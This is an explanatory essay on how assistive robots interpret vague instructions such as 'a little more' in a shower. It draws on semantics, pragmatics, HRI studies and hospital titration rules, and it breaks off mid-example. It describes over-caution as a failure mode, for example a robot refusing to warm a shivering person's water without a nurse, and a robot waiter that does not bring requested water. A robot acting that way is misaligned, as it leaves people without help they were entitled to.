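# Literal and contextual interpretation of instructions in assistive and embodied AI: what a system should do when told "a little more"

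## What "a little more" leaves open

Assistive robots help people with bodily tasks that illness, injury or age has made hard, such as eating, washing and getting out of bed. They are a form of embodied AI, which perceives and acts in a physical or simulated world through a body such as a robot arm. Some now take instructions in ordinary speech. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called BRIDGE, which helps older adults with scratching, feeding and wiping, and changes its position, speed or pressure when they tell it to.

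People rarely spell out such instructions, and instead say "a bit higher", "gentler" or "a little more". These instructions are underspecified, meaning that their words leave open something a listener needs to know to carry them out. Broadly, a machine can either go by the words alone (literal interpretation) or fill the gaps from the person, the task and the surroundings (contextual interpretation), and either approach can hurt somebody.

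Take a care robot that holds a shower at 38 °C for a seated person. The person says "a little more". The robot's upper limit is 41 °C, so it has three degrees of headroom, the distance between the present level and the highest permitted one. Before it changes anything, the robot has to settle several things:

- What should increase? It could be the heat, the flow of water or the time under the shower. If the person has just asked for the spray nearer the shoulder, it could be the position of the robot's arm.
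- In which direction? After "warmer", the words ask for more heat. After "cooler", they ask for less.
- From what baseline, that is, from what level does the increase count? The thermometer reads 38 °C, but the person may be comparing with how the water felt a minute ago, or with yesterday's shower.
- By how much?
- For how long? The person may want the change for the rest of the shower, or only while the robot rinses a stiff shoulder.
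- Is it a request at all? The person may be answering a daughter in the doorway, or thinking aloud about how much longer to sit there.

BRIDGE has a rule for choosing the quantity and the direction. It passes each new remark to a large language model together with the most recent exchange, and Wang and colleagues instruct the model to apply "a little more" to whatever the user changed last. So "a little bit more" after "go faster" produces another, smaller increase in speed. A human helper would do roughly the same, and it will often be right. The rule does not cover cases where the person has not yet asked for any change, which could easily happen in the shower.

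### Another helping, or a bigger one

Part of the difficulty is that "more" has both an additive and a comparative reading. Greenberg's *Additivity in the Domain of Eventualities* illustrates the additive reading with Oliver Twist, the workhouse boy in Dickens who says he wants some more gruel. He wants gruel in addition to what he has already eaten, and any amount would count, even if it were less than the first bowl. In the comparative reading, "more" means a greater amount or level than before. English uses one word for both, while German, French, Italian and Chinese, among others, have a separate word for the additive sense.

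The additive and comparative readings can give quite different amounts. In Greenberg's example, a runner covers three kilometres in the morning and "2 kilometers more" in the afternoon. On the additive reading, he runs two kilometres in the afternoon, for a total of five that day. On the comparative reading, he runs two kilometres further than he did in the morning, which makes five in the afternoon and eight that day. The same ambiguity arises if a pain pump gave a patient three units of a drug this morning and the patient now asks for "two more". The pump should deliver two units on the additive reading and five on the comparative one.

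An instruction without a number is ambiguous in the same way. For a person at the table, "a little more" can mean another spoonful or a larger one. For a patient on a drip, it can mean another dose or a higher rate, and a higher rate keeps delivering extra drug until someone turns it down.

Greenberg's analysis also explains why "more" works differently with temperature than with amounts of water. A measure is additive if, for any two things that do not overlap, the measure of both together equals the sum of their separate measures: f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Volume is additive, since three litres and two litres make five, but temperature is not, because pouring water at 20 degrees into water at 10 degrees does not give water at 30. This is why it sounds odd to say that 30-degree water spilled on the carpet and "10 degrees more" spilled on the bed. The evidence is a linguist's sense of which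 English sentences sound wrong, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute.

If the person means heat, only the comparative reading makes sense, and the robot should make the water warmer. If the person means water, both readings are possible. The robot should keep the shower running if the request is for more litres, and open the valve further if it is for a greater flow. If the person means time, the robot should keep the shower running at the same temperature and flow.

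### No fixed size

Even if the robot has established that the person wants warmer water, it still has to decide how much warmer. "Warm", "heavy" and "tall" are gradable words, meaning that they describe properties that come in degrees, and no fixed point on the scale marks where they start to apply. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness*, there is no absolute answer to whether a man 180 cm in height should be called tall. One way to model this is to replace the fixed cut-off with a variable one, drawn from a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The chance that "tall" fits then rises smoothly with height, from about 16% at 175 cm to 50% at 180 cm and about 84% at 185 cm.

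"Little" works in a similar way. Heim's *Little* treats the word as a kind of negation on a scale. A parcel that weighs little has a weight below a neutral zone, the range where things count as neither light nor heavy. Context sets that zone, and the word itself specifies no quantity. "A little" differs from "little" because it implies at least some increase, but it also depends on context. It is a degree modifier, a word or phrase that sets the strength of a change, and no single amount fits both "a little more salt" and "a little more bathwater".

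Heim also shows that "little" can be ambiguous when combined with a word like "can". "We can grow very little" may mean that slow growth is possible, or that only slow growth is possible. The difference would matter medically if a nurse told a feeding robot that a patient on restricted fluids "can drink very little". This could mean that a few sips are enough but a full cup is also fine, or that a few sips are the maximum.

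Designers of a working system have to choose a number. Wang and colleagues let a plain "faster" or "harder" double the current value, cap any single increase at about triple, and let the language model choose a smaller factor for words such as "slightly". A factor is reasonable for speed and pressure, because zero means no speed or no pressure. It would work badly for shower temperature, which BRIDGE does not control. A modest factor of 1.2 turns 38 °C into 45.6 °C. The same water measures 100.4 °F, and 1.2 times that is about 49 °C. Both results overshoot the limit, and they differ only because Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero at different temperatures. The size of "a little" has to be set for each quantity, and probably for each person, since people differ over how much the phrase covers.

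Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, describes the paradox of the heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, so by repetition a single grain is a heap. Small increases in shower temperature raise the same problem. If each request for "a little more" adds half a degree, six requests take the water from 38 °C to the limit of 41 °C, yet no single step seems to be the one that made it too hot.

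### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing information

The instruction has different kinds of gaps, which need different repairs. It is ambiguous if it has distinct readings, such as more heat or more water. It is vague if one reading lacks a sharp boundary, such as how many degrees count as "a little". A robot may also lack a fact, which Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) call "uncertainty". In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, they complain that roboticists use these terms interchangeably, and they sort a set of household instructions by the kind of gap each contains. The table compares three of their examples with the shower.

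| Kind of gap | Instruction from Sun and colleagues | Cause | In the shower | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "Pick up the toy car from under the table" | The car is out of the robot's view | The robot has no reading of the temperature at the skin | Looking or measuring |
| Ambiguity | "Pick up the apple on the table" | There are several apples | More heat, or more water | Finding out which one the person means |
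| Vagueness | "Clean this table thoroughly" | "Thoroughly" has no exact boundary | How many degrees "a little" covers | Choosing a sensible value and watching the response |

Many instructions combine these gaps. "Move closer to the table" is ambiguous in a room with several tables and vague about how close to move. "Bring me the small box from the other room later" has all three gaps, and so does "a little more" when said in the shower.

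The sorting matters because a fix for one gap can be useless for another. A better thermometer does not help the robot work out whether the person wants more heat or more flow. Asking "warmer, or more water?" resolves that ambiguity, but asking "how much is a little?" will probably get the answer "oh, just a little", which leaves the vagueness unresolved. According to Sun and colleagues, KnowNo, a well-known framework that generates several candidate actions and has the robot ask for help when it cannot narrow them down, handles ambiguity and missing information but overlooks vagueness. This omission matters in care work, where so many instructions concern how hard, how hot or how fast to do something.

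The borders between ambiguity, vagueness and missing information are less clear than a table suggests. Sun and colleagues base their scheme on dictionary definitions and worked examples, without an experiment, and they allow for an "epistemic vagueness" that comes from the robot's own limited knowledge and coincides with missing information. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity, because one vague expression corresponds to many more precise ones. Kennedy's overview *Ambiguity and vagueness* stresses how far the two differ in their behaviour, their causes and the tools that suit them. Kennedy's separation is more useful for someone building the shower robot, because the robot can list two readings and ask about them but can't do the same for every temperature between 38 and 41 degrees.

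### Requests that do not look like requests

The person in the shower might say "It's a bit cold" instead of "a little more". Taken literally, this only describes the water. Ruytenbeek, in *Indirect Speech Acts*, uses almost the same sentence, "It's cold in here", as an example of an indirect request. The speaker mentions only the temperature but conveys a wish for the window to be closed. In *Expression and Meaning* (1979), the philosopher John Searle describes such an utterance as a request made by making a statement.

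The standard account of how listeners manage this comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) proposes that people in a conversation expect one another to contribute what its shared purpose requires at that point. He calls this the cooperative principle and divides it into maxims: give enough information and not too much, say what you have grounds to believe, be relevant, and be clear. A listener uses these expectations to infer what the speaker means from the words. When the person says that the water is a bit cold, the robot is holding the shower, and their shared purpose is to get the person washed in comfort. Merely reporting the temperature would not serve that purpose. The remark becomes relevant if the person wants the robot to do something about the cold, so the listener takes it as a request for warmer water.

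The same reasoning applies to "a little more". A speaker who wanted something surprising would have said so, and the brevity of the phrase suggests that the person thinks the rest is obvious. Grice extends his maxims to physical help. If he is mending a car and needs four screws, he expects his helper to hand him four, "rather than two or six". In the shower, the person hasn't specified an amount, so the helper also has to work out how much they want.

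Davies (2000) argues that readers keep confusing Grice's technical term "cooperation" with the everyday idea of being helpful, and that his deeper concerns were rationality and the difference between what a sentence means and what a speaker means by it. A robot can likewise cooperate in Grice's sense while declining a request. If it replies "the water is already at your nurse's limit", it has understood the request, and its refusal is relevant, truthful and brief.

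People do talk to robots in this indirect way. In *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018) had 49 participants give orders to a robot controlled by a hidden operator. The robot served either as a waiter or as a machine for knocking down towers of cans. Of 295 remarks that bore on the task, 52% were indirect. On average, about three quarters of a person's remarks were indirect in the restaurant, compared with about a sixth with the towers. For half of the participants, the robot took every indirect request literally, answering "I need you to" with thanks for an interesting fact. IEEE Spectrum's *How Not to Order Water From a Robot Waiter* reprints an exchange in which a customer asked twice whether they could have one water. The robot replied both times that this was permissible, but brought no water. Some people shifted toward phrasing that worked,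 but many remained indirect even though the robot plainly could not follow them. Bathing and feeding have strong customs of politeness, so they probably resemble the restaurant more than the towers.

In *Can you pass that tool?*, a laboratory study with 36 people, Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues (2025) also found that participants trusted a robot more and rated the team's performance higher when the robot understood indirect requests, though the benefit varied with the task. Human operators interpreted the requests for the robot, so the study shows that good interpretation helps, but not whether a machine can do it.

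The indirect reading can also be wrong. "Can you open the door?" is usually a request, but *Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation* points out that a caregiver may sincerely be asking whether a disabled person is able to open it. A robot that opened the door would spoil the assessment. In BRIDGE, the robot responds to "This doesn't feel good" with an open question, but it treats "I'm sore" as irrelevant and carries on. A human carer who heard "I'm sore" while wiping someone's arm would surely ease off or ask.

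### Two ways to fail a body

Literal over-compliance means doing what an instruction says or permits even though the situation shows that the speaker does not want it. For example, a person who is still chewing says "more", and a feeding robot immediately brings the next spoonful to their mouth. This follows the request, but the person may choke.

Over-caution means refusing, stalling or doing too little when the request was reasonable and safe. For example, the person in the shower is shivering and the water is three degrees below the limit, but the robot says it cannot change the temperature without a nurse. This avoids a burn but leaves the person wet and cold. Literal reading can cause over-caution as easily as the opposite failure. The waiter robot, for instance, said that water was permissible but didn't bring any.

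A chatbot can fail in both ways too, but its user can usually discard the bad answer and try again, whereas nobody can take back a scald, a swallowed mouthful or an injected dose. Physical effects can also be delayed. When a robot turns a shower valve, the hose still holds water at the old temperature, so the person feels no change and says "a little more" twice more. If the robot adds a degree each time, the water is on its way to 41 °C before the first extra degree reaches the skin. Drugs act with a longer delay.

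An unclear instruction can also make a robot move unpredictably. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) reports tests of π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into arm movements. Given the underspecified instruction "Put the apple away", the arm moved at random without targeting the apple. This was one small tabletop test, but random movement that is only a nuisance near a plate would be hazardous near a person's face.

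The speaker may also be unable to correct the machine. A seated person may be unable to reach the tap or stand up, and may have too little feeling in the legs to notice the heat. Even alert users don't reliably notice what the machine does. In the study of BRIDGE, 18 people aged 74 to 90 told the robot how hard to wipe their forearm, and in one condition the robot paused after each command and then carried on exactly as before. At least three quarters of the success ratings for that condition were still 5 or above on a 7-point scale. Some of those people may have liked the original pressure, but participants also told the researchers that they had felt the pressure change when it had not. If the person in the shower says nothing, that is therefore only weak evidence that the robot guessed right.

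These problems get worse as a robot takes more actions. In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a care home in 2036 where a resident tells a robot to run a bath, "nice and toasty". They calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day.

### Four answers

Designers have proposed four ways to handle an instruction like "a little more". They can fix its meaning in advance, so that the phrase always triggers the same agreed change, such as one degree of heat. They can have the system infer the meaning from a context model, which is its stored or inferred information about the person, the task and the surroundings. They can have it check with the person before acting, either through clarification, where it asks which reading the person means, or through confirmation, where it states what it is about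 to do and waits for a yes. Or they can let it act at once in small steps within fixed limits, using the person's response to each step to decide whether to take another.

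## First answer: fix the meaning in advance

The simplest way to deal with "a little more" is to settle what it does before anyone gets into the shower. The designer draws up a short list of commands and ties each one to a single action. The user learns the list, and the robot ignores everything else. For the shower, the list might look like this:

| Command | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| "Warmer" | Raises the set temperature by 1 °C |
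| "Cooler" | Lowers the set temperature by 1 °C |
| "More water" | Raises the flow by 1 litre a minute |
| "Less water" | Lowers the flow by 1 litre a minute |
| "Longer" | Adds two minutes to the shower |
| "Stop" | Shuts the valve and holds the arm still |

A speech recogniser compares each remark with the six entries. If one matches, the controller looks up the action and carries it out. If none matches, as with "a little more", the robot leaves the water as it is, or perhaps plays a reminder of the six commands. The designer could add the phrase as another way of saying "warmer", but then anyone who wanted more water would get hotter water every time.

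The table specifies most of what the phrase alone does not. "Warmer" gives the quantity and the direction. The baseline is the current setting, regardless of what the person remembers of yesterday's shower. The change is one degree and lasts until the next command. If every command must begin with the robot's name, a remark to a daughter does not count as a request.

Users can predict what such a robot will do. Someone who has said "warmer" twice knows that saying "cooler" twice will undo it. BRIDGE instead lets a language model choose how much "slightly" adds, so the same word could produce a different change next time. Feeding robots that let people pick a speed from 0 to 5 also fix the meaning in advance, as the shower table does.

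Engineers can also test every command in every state, which would be impossible if the system accepted any sentence a person might say. Suppose the shower has seven temperature settings, from 35 to 41 °C, and five flow settings. Six commands in each of the 35 possible states make 210 cases, and an engineer could try them all.

When something goes wrong, the log shows which part failed. If it reads "warmer, 38 to 39" and the water came out at 43, the valve failed. If the person said "longer" and the log has "warmer", the recogniser failed. If everything worked as designed and the water still hurt someone, the table was wrong, and whoever approved it is responsible. In a system that infers what people mean, the fault could lie in any of a series of guesses.

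### Cameras that take spoken commands

Some surgeons already work this way. In keyhole surgery, the surgeon sees the operation through a thin camera that an assistant usually holds and moves on request. *Minimally invasive single-site surgery for the digestive system*, a review from 2011, lists several robotic holders that manufacturers developed to avoid the problems of a human assistant. The best known is AESOP, which later accepted spoken commands.

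With voice control, the surgeon says "up", "down", "in" or "out" and the camera moves. According to *User interfaces for actuated scope maneuvering in surgical systems*, a 2023 review, this resembles the way surgeons already talk to assistants, and it causes no physical fatigue. Hand controls interrupt the surgeon's work and often cause pain in the fingers and thumb. A typical task takes about two seconds by voice. But background noise can interfere with speech recognition, and surgeons dislike the long delay when they have to repeat commands.

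Any fixed step requires some repetition. Covering a distance D in steps of size s takes about D/s commands, and the result can miss the desired point by up to s/2. Halving the step halves the maximum error but doubles the number of commands.

A designer can avoid this by letting the movement continue until the user ends it, but the user may forget to do so. Yang, Vadivelu and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of accuracy and efficiency of two control strategies*, tested a foot-operated camera holder with surgeons. Simple, separate commands proved more predictable, and users sometimes forgot to stop the camera until it reached a preset boundary. Users could make the same mistake with a shower that kept warming until someone said "stop".

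The person giving the commands may not be the one who benefits. Wijsman, Molenaar and colleagues (2019), in *Ergonomics in handheld and robot-assisted camera control*, randomly assigned 30 operations to a human camera holder or a robotic one called AutoLap. The robot improved the assistant's ergonomics but did not change those of the surgeon, who steered it.

This is decent evidence that short commands are workable, though it concerns speed and comfort more than misunderstanding. Surgeons are also close to ideal users, because they have trained on the device, are wide awake, and see on a screen what each command did. The person in the shower may have had no training, and feels the effect of a command only after the water already in the hose has run out.

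### How hospitals limit vague orders

A closer parallel to "a little more" comes from intensive care, where nurses often turn a drug drip up or down according to how the patient responds, a practice called titration. An order to "turn it up a bit if the pressure drops" would be ambiguous in much the same ways as the instruction to the shower robot.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, does not accept orders like that. Its *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide* (2026) requires a hospital's written policy to list what a titration order must contain: the drug, the route into the body, and the five items in the table below. The example comes from the Commission's guidance page *Medication Administration*, and the last column adapts it to the shower.

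| Required element | Example order | Shower equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 10 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 38 °C |
| Size of each change | 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 1 °C |
| Interval between changes | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Maximum | 60 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 41 °C |
| Goal | The desired response or a target score, for example on a sedation scale | The person says the water is comfortable |

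A nurse who follows this order needs ten increases, and therefore at least 50 minutes, to reach the maximum. A similar interval would be useful in the shower's command table. If "warmer" worked at most once a minute, three requests within that minute would add one degree instead of three.

The Joint Commission wants nurses to administer drugs consistently and to avoid dosing decisions that their licence may not cover. Baker, Campbell and Petrovic defend the rule on its behalf in *Proper Titration Orders Are Essential for Patient Safety* (2022). They write that medication errors harm about 5% of hospital patients, and that errors with adjustable drips are especially common and tend to be more severe. The most frequent error is a missing limit, or a failure to keep to one. This is a strong argument for setting a maximum, but a weaker one for prescribing the exact size of every step.

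Range orders leave more to the nurse, because they give a span of doses or times instead of one figure. The Joint Commission allows them where a hospital's own policy does. In Relias Media's *What is policy for 'range' orders?*, Susan Paparella of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices gives the example of a very loose order for Tylenol, 325 to 1,000 mg, every two to four hours, for headache, fever or pain. She calls such orders "don't bother me orders". Under this one, a patient could get anywhere from just under 2 grams a day to 12 grams, about three times the usual adult maximum.

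Even a tighter range can mislead trained staff. *Range Dose Orders* (2016), from the medication safety organisation ISMP Canada, discusses the order "Morphine 5-10 mg q4h PRN", meaning 5 to 10 mg every four hours as needed. On one reading, the nurse gives a single dose every four hours and may make each one larger, such as 5 mg at eight o'clock, 7.5 mg at noon and 10 mg at four. On the other, a patient who had 5 mg at eight can have another 5 mg at ten, and so has had 10 mg by eleven instead of 5. The choice is again between a bigger helping and another one. ISMP Canada recommends that each hospital fix its approach in a written policy, for instance by making prescribers write 5 mg every hour as needed, up to 10 mg in four hours.

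Many nurses think the titration rules go too far. In a survey of 781 critical care nurses, 80% said the standards delayed care (Davidson, Doran and Petty, 2021, *Survey of nurses' experiences applying The Joint Commission's medication management titration standards*). A companion study, *Thematic Analysis of Nurses' Experiences With The Joint Commission's Medication Management Titration* (Davidson, Chechel and colleagues, 2021), concluded that the rules themselves do harm, partly by limiting nurses' autonomy. Both studies report the views of nurses who work under the rules and didn't measure what happened to patients, but 80% is a large enough share to take seriously.

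The Joint Commission does let a titration order give a range for the starting rate, the step, the interval and the goal, but its list does not include the maximum. VUMC's *Initial rate ranges for titratable infusions* (2023) announced that Vanderbilt's medical centre would adopt ranges for the starting rate of some drips, so that nurses could choose a dose to suit the patient. The hospital also expected nurses' recorded rates to match the orders more often, which suggests that some nurses had been departing from the single rate ordered.

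Departures from orders seem to be common. The Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025), a presentation of recent hospital survey results, lists failure to give drugs as ordered as the top medication problem, with 720 findings against 223 for the next. A robot would follow its table every time, which is an advantage when the table is right and a drawback when a good nurse would have departed from it.

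### Soupmeat and hamburgers

A deeper objection, from philosophers and lawyers, is that no list of commands can fully fix what counts as obeying them. The nineteenth-century legal writer Francis Lieber, in *Legal and Political Hermeneutics*, imagines a housekeeper who hands a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat". To obey, the servant has to work out eight things she did not say. For example, the money is for the meat and isn't a present, he should buy the cut this household normally uses from the usual butcher or one nearby, and the meat is for the family and not for him. If she had spelled out all eight, each would have needed explanations of its own. Lieber recalls nursery stories about a pedant who starves because he tries to speak with perfect clarity and never manages to ask for anything.

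William Hammond, who edited the 1880 edition of Lieber's book, adds a real case. In 1838 a steamboat's boiler exploded on the Thames and killed a fireman. The coroner's jury described the boiler, the scalding water and the burning cinders at great length. A court still found the document defective, because it did not state the time of the explosion and because "instantly died" might mean the next day. Even numbers can be ambiguous. Hammond cites a lease in which "a thousand" rabbits meant 1,200.

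In *Literal Meaning* (1978), Searle turns this into an argument about language itself. He imagines ordering a hamburger, medium rare, with ketchup and mustard. The waiter brings one sealed inside a cubic yard of solid plastic, or one that is a mile wide. Neither fulfils the order, although he said exactly what he meant and none of his words was ambiguous or vague. Similarly, if someone told to "shut the door" sawed the door and its frame out of the wall, stood them in the middle of the room and clicked the latch, most people would say the door was not shut.

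The customer could add "and no plastic", but Searle argues that such additions can never make an order complete, because the assumptions behind it are indefinite in number and stating any one of them relies on further assumptions. He concludes that a sentence determines what counts as obedience only against a background that the sentence does not contain. He still accepts that words have literal meanings, and compares them with motion, which is real even though a body moves only relative to something else.

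The command table has the same weakness. "Warmer" raises the water temperature by one degree. If the shower head has slipped and now points at the wall, the robot can carry out the command perfectly while the person stays cold. If it points at the person's face, the warmer water goes there. The designer can add a rule that the spray must land on the body below the neck, but then needs another rule to account for the dressing on the person's leg.

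An engineer might answer that meanings are conventions, so people can agree on a meaning that needs no background. Searle considers this and replies, a little tentatively, that perception and belief depend on a background too. Someone who sees a cat on a mat assumes that they are not upside down and that no hidden wires hold the cat up. A sentence cut off from all such assumptions would lose its connection with what people see and believe. Searle also admits that his examples are weird and leaves open whether anyone could in principle write down the whole background.

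A better reply is that a convention can work without a complete definition if the people using it have learned to use it the same way. No customer has to rule out mile-wide hamburgers, because waiters know what a hamburger is. Lieber himself thinks that speakers must ultimately rely on common sense and good faith. A designer can also build some of the background assumptions into the bathroom, with a bracket that keeps the spray below shoulder height and a valve that keeps the water from exceeding 41 °C. For a trained surgeon moving a camera inside a patient, this reply seems good enough. The assumptions still exist, but they rarely fail, and the surgeon notices when they do.

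Fixing the meaning in advance works much less well in the shower. The morphine order shows that even nurses, who share a profession and a notation, can read one line in two ways until their hospital picks one reading. A resident on their first morning has had no training. Someone who is tired may forget the set word and say "hotter", which is not on the list. A person with dementia may learn the six commands on Monday and forget them by Wednesday. Some people will keep hinting, as many of the robot waiter's customers did.

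Usually the robot is over-cautious. It recognises no command and does nothing, so the person gets cold. A looser recogniser that listens for single words can do worse. If it treats "cold" as a synonym for "cooler", it responds to "it's a bit cold" by making the water colder. A trained carer could give the commands instead, which solves the vocabulary problem but takes control of the shower away from the person using it.

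### When one degree is too much

Even when a trained user says the right word, the result can be unsafe, because it depends on the starting temperature. "Warmer" raises 38 °C to a harmless 39 °C, but it raises 40.5 °C to 41.5 °C, which is over the limit. A designer who tested only whole degrees would miss this, because one-degree steps from 38 °C never land on 40.5 °C, but a nurse could easily set the tap to that temperature by hand.

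The obvious repair is to cap the result. If T is the present temperature, the new one is the smaller of T + 1 and 41. "Warmer" then adds a full degree at 38 °C, half a degree at 40.5 °C and nothing at 41 °C. This is safe, but "warmer" no longer always means one degree, and a person who gets no change may think that the robot did not hear. The robot could instead refuse any step that would go past 41 °C. This keeps the meaning constant, but at 40.5 °C it denies the person half a degree that they were allowed to have. Alternatively, each command could raise the temperature by half the remaining gap to 41 °C. From 38 °C, the steps would be 1.5 degrees, then 0.75, then 0.375, and hardly any user could predict them.

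Capping is probably the best of these, provided the robot tells the person that the water has reached its limit. It does not help when a step stays within the limit but is still too large. In the example drip order, the first increase of 5 raises the rate by half, while the last one before the maximum raises it by about 9%. Whether either is "a little" depends on the drug and the patient. Similarly, raising the water temperature from 39 °C to 40 °C may be pleasant for one person and make another feel faint. A designer can add rows to the table for frail users, long showers and hot days, but somebody then has to notice which row applies.

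## Second answer: infer the meaning from the person and the situation

A good carer routinely notices which row applies. They know that a resident likes a hot shower, felt faint on Monday and has already been under the water for ten minutes, and they interpret "a little more" with all of that in mind. Contextual inference is the idea that a robot should do the same. It should treat the words as evidence of what the person wants, usually the best evidence there is, and combine them with everything else it knows. The person then doesn't have to learn a list of commands. They can say "a little more", "it's a bit cold" or something the designer never thought of, and the robot works out the most likely meaning.

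### Small circles and long lines

DeVault and Stone (2004), in *Interpreting Vague Utterances in Context*, showed how a program could infer the meaning of vague words from context with almost no built-in information about them. Their program, FIGLET, draws cartoon faces from English instructions such as "Make two small circles". It has no stored size for "small" or length for "long". DeVault and Stone treat "draw a long line" as though it meant "draw a line with, you know, length", so the program has to get the length from the context. That context includes facts about faces (a mouth can be a line but a head can't), the progress of the drawing, and whatever the user has just mentioned.

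Suppose the page is blank and the user asks for two small circles. FIGLET tries several cut-offs for "small", based on the usual sizes of an eye, a mouth and a head. If anything up to the size of a head is small, the circles could be any two of four parts (two eyes, a mouth and a head), giving six possible pairs. If the cut-off is the size of a mouth, three pairs remain, and if it is the size of an eye, only the two eyes remain. DeVault and Stone assume that a speaker normally has one definite thing in mind, so the program adopts the cut-off that leaves a single interpretation and draws the eyes.

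The user's next instruction is "Draw a long line underneath". The next part to draw below the eyes is the mouth, so FIGLET only has to decide how long to make it. It could match the length of one eye, of both eyes together, of a standard mouth or of the head. A mouth has to fit inside the head, which rules out the head's length. The user must have had some reason to say "long", so FIGLET chooses the longest remaining option, the length of both eyes together.

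Some of this applies to the shower. If the valve is already fully open, "a little more" can't mean a stronger flow, so it could mean more heat or more time. If the person has just complained of the cold, they probably mean heat. The amount is harder to infer, because temperature varies continuously, while a face has only a few parts to choose from. The robot could still use reference points, such as the size of the last change or the temperature this person usually settles on.

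DeVault and Stone had not yet tested FIGLET on users, partly because it took between one and a few tens of seconds to interpret an instruction. They also point out that its answers can't be marked right or wrong, since a vague word has no correct value. In their view, the best test would be whether ordinary users accept what the program does and rarely feel they need to renegotiate. That is a sensible test for a drawing, which users can see at once, but a weaker one for somebody who may not notice what a robot has changed.

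Sometimes a formula can replace the reasoning. *Is the Red Square Big?* (Pezzelle and Fernández, 2019) uses one that earlier researchers had fitted to people's use of "tall". An object counts as big if its size exceeds T = Max − k(Max − Min), where Max and Min are the largest and smallest sizes in view and k is about 0.29. A square of size 70 is small when sizes run from 30 to 120, because T is about 94, but big when they run from 30 to 80, because T is then about 65.

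### A robot that measures the room

In *Enhancing Interpretation of Ambiguous Voice Instructions based on the Environment* (2017), Muthugala, Srimal and Jayasekara describe a household robot they built to turn words like "little" into distances. They argue that a person told to "move little forward" might walk 1 to 1.5 metres with five metres of clear floor ahead, but only 20 to 30 cm if the wall were a metre away. These distances are plausible, but the researchers offer them as an illustration and did not measure them.

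Their robot accepts commands made of "go" or "move", then "little", "medium" or "far", then a direction. It converts the middle word into centimetres with fuzzy logic, a method that lets something belong partly to a category. For example, the free space in a room might count as 30% small and 70% medium. The robot then applies the rules for small and medium spaces, weights the results by those shares, and blends them into one distance. The size of the room determines what counts as a small or large free space. The output also scales with a reference distance, normally the distance to the first obstacle in the robot's path.

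How far the robot moves depends mostly on the reference distance. In the runs that Muthugala and colleagues report in detail, "medium" was about two-thirds of that distance every time: 181 cm out of 272, 183 out of 275, and 48 out of 72. "Little" meant 86 cm when a user sent the robot left and 36 cm when the same user, in the same layout, sent it forward from another spot. Pointing played no part in either movement, so the difference came from the surroundings.

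An obstacle can also mislead the robot. In one trial, something stood 33 cm in front of it, and "move far forward" produced a movement of 29 cm, although the user could have meant a place well beyond the obstacle. Muthugala and colleagues therefore let users point. A motion sensor finds the person's elbow and wrist, and the robot extends the line between them until it meets the floor. People do not point accurately enough for the robot to drive to that spot, so it uses the spot only to choose a reference distance:

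- If the spot is more than 1.5 times as far away as the first obstacle, the robot measures to a farther obstacle instead.
- If the spot is less than 0.75 times as far away, the robot measures to a nearer object beside its path, if there is one.
- Otherwise, or if nobody points, it keeps the first obstacle.

When the user repeated "move far forward" and pointed to a place 121 cm away, the reference distance rose from 33 to 252 cm. The robot drove 199 cm, around the obstacle.

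Five healthy graduate students, about 25 years old on average, then steered the robot to marked goals in ten layouts, with the pointing module on and off. With the module on, they needed fewer commands in eight layouts, usually one to three fewer. They needed the same number in the other two, where pointing did not change the reference distance. They rated the robot's interpretation of vague commands 8.0 out of 10 with the module and 6.4 without it. The differences in command count and rating were both statistically significant.

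This is reasonable evidence that pointing helps, but not that a variable "little" beats a fixed one. Both versions of the robot adjusted distances to the room, and nobody tested a version in which "little" always meant, say, 50 cm. One user's behavior even counts against the variable "little". With the module off, they avoided "move little forward" in one layout and took a detour, because they had learned from experience that the robot's formula would take it too far.

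In the shower, the obvious equivalent of free floor is headroom, the gap between the current temperature and the 41 °C limit. Headroom limits how far the robot may raise the temperature, but it is a poor guide to how much warmer the person wants the water. A wall helps the robot interpret "a little" because the speaker can see it too and chooses words accordingly. The person in the shower can't see the temperature limit and may not know that it exists. If "a little" meant a third of the headroom, it would add one degree at 38 °C and a third of a degree at 40 °C. If a nurse raised the limit to 44 °C, the same words would add two degrees at 38 °C, although the person's wishes had not changed.

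### Working out the shower

The person's usual preferences and the other things they could have said would be better evidence, and rational speech act models combine the two. Frank and Goodman introduced the approach in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), which expresses mathematically Grice's idea that speakers choose their words sensibly. These models contain a literal listener, who knows only which words fit which situations, and a speaker, who favours words that would lead the literal listener to the intended meaning. A pragmatic listener, in this case the robot, then works backwards from the words to what such a speaker probably wanted.

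Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot already knows the person wants heat, and that the only possible rises are 1, 2 and 3 °C. Before the person speaks, the robot gives these rises probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, known as priors. The person can say "a little more", which fits a rise of 1 or 2 °C; "more", which fits all three; or "a lot more", which fits 2 or 3 °C.

The literal listener comes first. It crosses out the rises that the words do not fit and rescales the remaining priors so that they add up to 1. For "a little more", the priors 0.5 and 0.3 remain, with a sum of 0.8. The rise of 1 °C therefore gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the rise of 2 °C gets 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The other phrases work the same way:

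| Rise wanted | Prior | After "a little more" | After "more" | After "a lot more" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 °C | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0 |
| +2 °C | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| +3 °C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

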